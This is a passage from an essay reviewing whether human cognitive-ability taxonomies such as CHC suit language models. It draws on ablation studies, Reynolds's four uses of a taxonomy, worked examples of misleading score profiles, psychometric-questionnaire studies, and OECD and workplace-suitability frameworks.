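| Qwen3-8B, retrieval heads | 38 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B, recall heads | 71 | 30 |

Qwen shows a double dissociation. In Llama, by this measure, suppressing the retrieval heads damaged recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did, although a second measure of answer quality gave the opposite result. The two models may therefore divide the work differently, and a category that fits the parts of one might not fit the parts of the other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the eight functions in advance and that a single head may serve several.

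### Boundaries that nobody chose in advance

A different approach is to damage a model without using any list of abilities and see what fails. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2-7B, another open model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They estimated which directions in the model's weights matter to a wide range of text and which matter to only a few inputs. They then removed the narrowly used directions from three layers, hoping to erase passages the model had memorised word for word.

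| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic as well as recall of stored facts, but spared logic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. This splits the formal reasoning domain that Han and colleagues found. The split looks a little like the human distinction between crystallised and fluid ability, although a calculation like this would seem to need reasoning as well as memory. It is only a single dissociation, because Merullo and colleagues did not report an edit that harmed logic and spared arithmetic. Arithmetic may just be more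 fragile, since one wrong digit spoils an answer.

The symptoms of damage can also depend on a division in the model's architecture that has no obvious equivalent in human brains. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damage to feed-forward blocks led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention produced a different set of symptoms.

### Whether human text gives models a human organisation

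Language models learn from what people write, so they might pick up the way human abilities are organised. If they did, applying human ability categories to them would be much more reasonable than applying those categories to machines in general.

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that also learned from human text but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another. Training on human text is evidently not enough to produce all four domains, and the domains don't just reflect differences in wording, such as social questions mentioning feelings and physical ones mentioning objects. But GPT-2 is far smaller and was trained on much less text, so the comparison can't rule out that human text contributes once a model is good enough to learn more from it.

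Their explanation is that the problems themselves favour separate machinery. They compare brains and language models to birds and bats, which evolved wings independently because wings are a good way to fly. The analogy is weaker than it looks because language models learn from the products of human brains, whereas bats didn't learn to fly by studying birds.

Networks can develop specialised parts without learning from human text. The networks that Saha and colleagues studied learned laboratory tasks without any text and developed separable parts for different tasks. Han and colleagues also cite image networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects and developed separate parts for each. It is still unclear whether the particular split between physical, social and formal reasoning requires human text, because every model that has shown it learned from human writing.

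Even if it holds, the argument from human text supports CHC less than it supports categories based on subject matter or the brain. Algebra tends to appear alongside more algebra in text, so a model may well learn to handle it with shared mechanisms. But CHC was built from correlations between abilities across people, and a page of algebra doesn't show whether its author also had a large vocabulary or a good memory for digits.

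## What each kind of taxonomy can be used for

A list of abilities can be useful even if it doesn't match the parts of a model or the differences between models. Whether it is good enough depends on what it is used for, and people who disagree about CHC sometimes want a taxonomy for different things.

### Four roles for a taxonomy

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four ways of using CHC to evaluate AI. Evaluators can use it to organise the content of a test, to summarise how scores covary across models, to interpret scores as measures of a capacity, or to predict something outside the test and make decisions. Each role needs its own evidence:

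| Role | Evidence it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organising test content | The tests fit their headings, and the headings leave no large gaps | Kyllonen's selection of tests; the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues; sorting tasks by serial depth |
| Summarising covariation | Enough scores from a stated set of models and tests | Ilić and Gignac's general factor; the eight dimensions of Maimon and colleagues |
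| Measuring a capacity | What the questions demand, how models answer them, and how the scores relate to other behaviour | The "underlying" abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues; skill quanta |
| Predicting or deciding | Accurate predictions for new cases of the relevant kind and, for decisions, the likely consequences and the alternatives | ADeLe's predictor; Zhu's comparison of factors with a plain average |

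Organising content requires the least from a taxonomy. Kyllonen's selection of tests could be good even if no two of them correlated in machines. Ablation studies belong with the measurement of capacities because they provide evidence about how a model produces its answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues use CHC both to choose tasks and to interpret the results as measures of underlying abilities, so they need evidence for both roles. They do not claim the last role, since they write that their measurement doesn't directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

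### Why evidence for one role does not support the next

A sensible way of sorting tests may not match how scores covary. Hou and colleagues took their groups of tests from established research traditions, but the models' scores showed little sign of those groups. Covariation also doesn't establish that a capacity underlies the scores. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor and still couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence or training on similar questions.

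Reynolds illustrates the step from capacity to prediction with two imaginary findings about legal work. In the first, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers who review an AI research tool's drafts catch 99 per cent of invented citations. These findings do not show that the reviewed drafts will nearly always be sound, because neither study measured whether the tool finds the right cases. If the tool overlooks a decisive case on 20 per cent of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings are true.

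In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries to two of these tools.

Combining the results of two studies can mislead, even when they cover the same systems and tasks. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors in their drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90 per cent of all errors. If the highest-scoring systems' errors are mostly omissions, and reviewers tend to miss omissions, then reviewers will catch less than 90 per cent of those systems' errors.

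Even with a good prediction, a law firm deciding whether to use the tool would still have to compare it with alternatives, such as using it only for search suggestions, and decide how many errors it will tolerate to save time.

However, evaluators don't have to fill the roles in order. ADeLe's ratings predict success on new benchmarks without any agreed account of what reasoning is. The law firm could also test the complete tool on a sample of its own requests without deciding whether the model has a general capacity for legal reasoning. The result would apply only to that tool and that kind of request, but that may be all the firm needs.

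Reynolds also points out that a model's profile is the same for every request, so it alone can't predict which requests will go wrong. The firm needs a description of the requests as well. This favours taxonomies that rate individual tasks, such as ADeLe's scales or serial depth, over those that only give each model a score per heading.

### An uneven profile that comes from the categories

A profile can also mislead about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Imagine a model that solves 90 per cent of shallow tasks, which need few successive steps, and 10 per cent of deep ones. Nothing else affects its success. An evaluator who has never heard of serial depth gives it 50 reasoning tasks and 50 memory tasks:

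| Test | Shallow tasks solved | Deep tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 36 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 74% |
| Memory | 9 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 26% |

The evaluator would conclude that the model reasons well and has a poor memory. Based on the old memory score, the evaluator would predict 26 per cent on a new memory test made up only of shallow tasks. The model would actually get 90 per cent, which the evaluator could have predicted from the tasks' depth.

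Suppose the developers release a version that solves half of the deep tasks and is otherwise unchanged. Its reasoning score rises from 74 to 82 per cent and its memory score from 26 to 58. They would appear to have repaired its memory, but they would only have improved how it handles long chains of steps.

Putting 25 shallow and 25 deep tasks in each test would remove the false contrast, because the original model would score 50 per cent on both. But the memory score would still predict the new test badly, since it would now predict 50 per cent instead of 90.

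An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. Another model has learned a lot of mathematics but few facts. It solves 90 per cent of mathematics questions and 10 per cent of general knowledge questions, whatever their depth. This time the evaluator sorts questions only by depth. The shallow set has 40 mathematics questions and 10 knowledge questions, and the deep set has the reverse, so the model scores 74 per cent on shallow questions and 26 per cent on deep ones. For a new test of deep mathematics questions, sorting by depth would predict a score of 26 per cent, while sorting by the human category of mathematics would correctly predict 90 per cent.

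These invented cases can't show which mistake is more common, but they suggest checking by scoring each combination of heading and depth separately. The first model would get about 90 per cent on shallow tasks and 10 per cent on deep ones under both headings, so the evaluator would see that the headings made no difference. The drawback is that this requires more questions, since ten headings at three depths make thirty combinations.

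### When human tests fail to predict behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' test scores predict their behaviour. The researchers gave 17 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then set them related practical tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and advising on moral dilemmas.

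The questionnaire scores correlated across models much as research on people would suggest. Sexism correlated with racism at .47. Respect for authority correlated at .43 with "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −.37. Someone who saw only these results might have thought the questionnaires worked.

But the questionnaires ranked the models differently from the practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions, so models that appeared less biased on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. These comparisons cover 16 models and exclude one that followed the instructions for the practical tasks too poorly. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women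 are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

Some of the mismatch may come from the practical measures. The researchers scored the letters partly by counting "communal" words, which are stereotypically female, and their published list includes "her" and "him". In English, "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so grammar alone would make letters about women look more communal. The models' sexism scores on this task were also close together, between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 would mean no stereotyping, so their order is rather uncertain.

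The housing scores differed much more, and larger models tended to show more bias. But a model can't steer anyone towards well-off neighbourhoods without information about which ones are well off, so a small model may look fair because it has little information about the cities.

Answers to the questionnaires were also unstable. When the researchers listed the possible answers in reverse order, which hardly affects people, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 27 per cent of its answers on sexism. Random instability could weaken a correlation but wouldn't by itself make one negative.

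The study concerns attitudes rather than abilities. A model can give the socially acceptable answer to a question about its attitudes without having any particular ability, whereas a mathematics test requires it to find the answer. These results therefore give little reason to doubt that mathematics tests predict mathematical performance, but they are a good reason to check predictions even when the expected covariation is found.

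### The practical case for human categories

Many of the people who have to read AI test results are not researchers. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) argues that policy makers can't follow progress across the thousands of separate tasks in a modern economy, but can follow a small number of abilities. The OECD rates AI on nine five-level scales, including reasoning, language, social interaction and physical skills. The top level of each scale represents every aspect of the human ability.

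The OECD also points out that human abilities change slowly, so the scales can stay the same while benchmarks become too easy and fall out of use. But the ratings age quickly. The first set describes the systems of November 2024 and is a poor guide to current ones. Experts also had to rely on their judgement for abilities that had no good tests, such as creativity and social interaction.

Human categories also make it easier to compare AI with jobs, because researchers have long described work by the abilities it requires. In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), the OECD calculates the gap between the abilities an occupation requires and those AI has. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for work that needs judgement in context, an understanding of other people, and responsibility. The OECD doesn't treat a small gap as a forecast of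 job losses, which also depend on regulation and employers' choices. Using the gap as a forecast would require evidence that occupations with small gaps change more.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, tried this matching with six models from Google and OpenAI. They estimated the models' abilities using about 19,500 benchmark questions that language models had rated for their demands, much as in ADeLe. They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, the employees imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by those points.

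Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and the order of the other models hardly changed from one activity to the next. Employees had named much the same abilities for nearly every activity, including planning, language and factual knowledge. The profiles therefore added little to an overall ranking for choosing among these six models, but they were more useful for choosing activities. When the researchers also considered each activity's importance, research, administration and data analysis looked like the best places to start using AI.

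Prunty and colleagues say the suitability scores can't give the probability that a model will succeed, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required.

Human categories are also appealing because they allow comparison with people. Such comparison is safest when people and models do the same tasks under the same conditions and the claim is only about how well they did. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people with AI agents on 30 tasks from cognitive psychology. The agents' scores were close to human scores on many tasks, but details of how the agents did the tasks distinguished them from people more reliably than the scores did.

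### What a human list may leave out

Lists of the skills that jobs require tend to emphasise what distinguishes one worker from another. A list based only on differences between working adults would have no reason to include object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when they are out of sight. Yet this was on average the weakest of the eight dimensions on which Prunty and colleagues scored the models. The models correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions that required it, compared with 56 to 65 per cent for the other dimensions. The exact level is doubtful because the questions were mostly text and the estimate was hard to separate from those for other abilities.

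The survey of employees then partly hid the problem again. Few of them chose object permanence as important, probably because people use it without noticing, so it had little influence on the suitability scores. On the study's logarithmic scale, the models averaged 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.02 for language and 0.29 for object permanence. An activity that depended equally on knowledge and language would have a suitability of 4.8. Giving object permanence a fifth of the weight would lower that to 3.9. Asking experts what their work requires therefore doesn't reliably correct for the gaps in a list derived from individual differences.

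The same finding also counts in favour of human psychology more broadly, because the idea of object permanence comes from research on infants. The objection applies most strongly to lists based on differences between adults.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that AI has uneven abilities because some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so training data contain little trace of them. If that is right, the missing abilities will also be hard to test for. The hypothesis wouldn't cover failures that have no human counterpart, such as spelling mistakes caused by splitting text into tokens.

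A complete list could still mislead if machines do the work differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and practised routines while a model may succeed by matching patterns. A tool can also make up for an ability the model lacks, for example when a separate program keeps track of where things are. Prunty and colleagues conclude that only results from actual use can show where human descriptions of a task stop being a good guide to what a machine needs.

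### Uses that survive the objection

Human headings are still useful for planning a set of tests, even though human factors may not describe models. An evaluator can start from CHC or a similar list, then add abilities that adults take for granted and difficulties that only machines have. Evaluators can also report results under familiar names, provided that "memory: 26 per cent" means only that the model passed 26 per cent of those memory tasks. A taxonomy can be used for prediction where someone has tested its predictions on new material, as Zhou and colleagues did for ADeLe.

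It does undermine treating a low score as evidence of a faulty component. A developer who took the memory score in the invented example at face value would try to improve the model's memory and might achieve nothing. It is equally unsafe to compare how much of an underlying ability people and machines have without evidence of measurement invariance.

Adding the scores under each heading into a total raises separate problems, whether or not the headings come from a human taxonomy. Reynolds points out that a gain of five points may not mean the same improvement in law as in mathematics. A total also lets a high score in mathematics offset a low score in law, even though mathematical skill doesn't make up for citing a court case that doesn't exist.

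A machine-native taxonomy is better for some purposes. Deciding whether to let a model write a longer chain of thought requires knowing the serial depth of the tasks, which no CHC category covers. Missing benchmark scores can be estimated using dimensions computed from other models' scores, and it hardly matters whether those dimensions have sensible names. Skill quanta would be the natural way to describe what a model gains from further training, if researchers could list them.

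Sühr and colleagues want tests designed specifically for AI to replace human ones, and Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the tasks models do in practice. Either kind would still need evidence that its scores predict how a model performs in its intended use. Burnell and colleagues accept that their ten faculties need such evidence too. They expect, for example, that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. They add that anyone deploying a system must test it on the actual work. Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to those from an aptitude test, which can help an employer draw up a shortlist but doesn't replace a probationary period.
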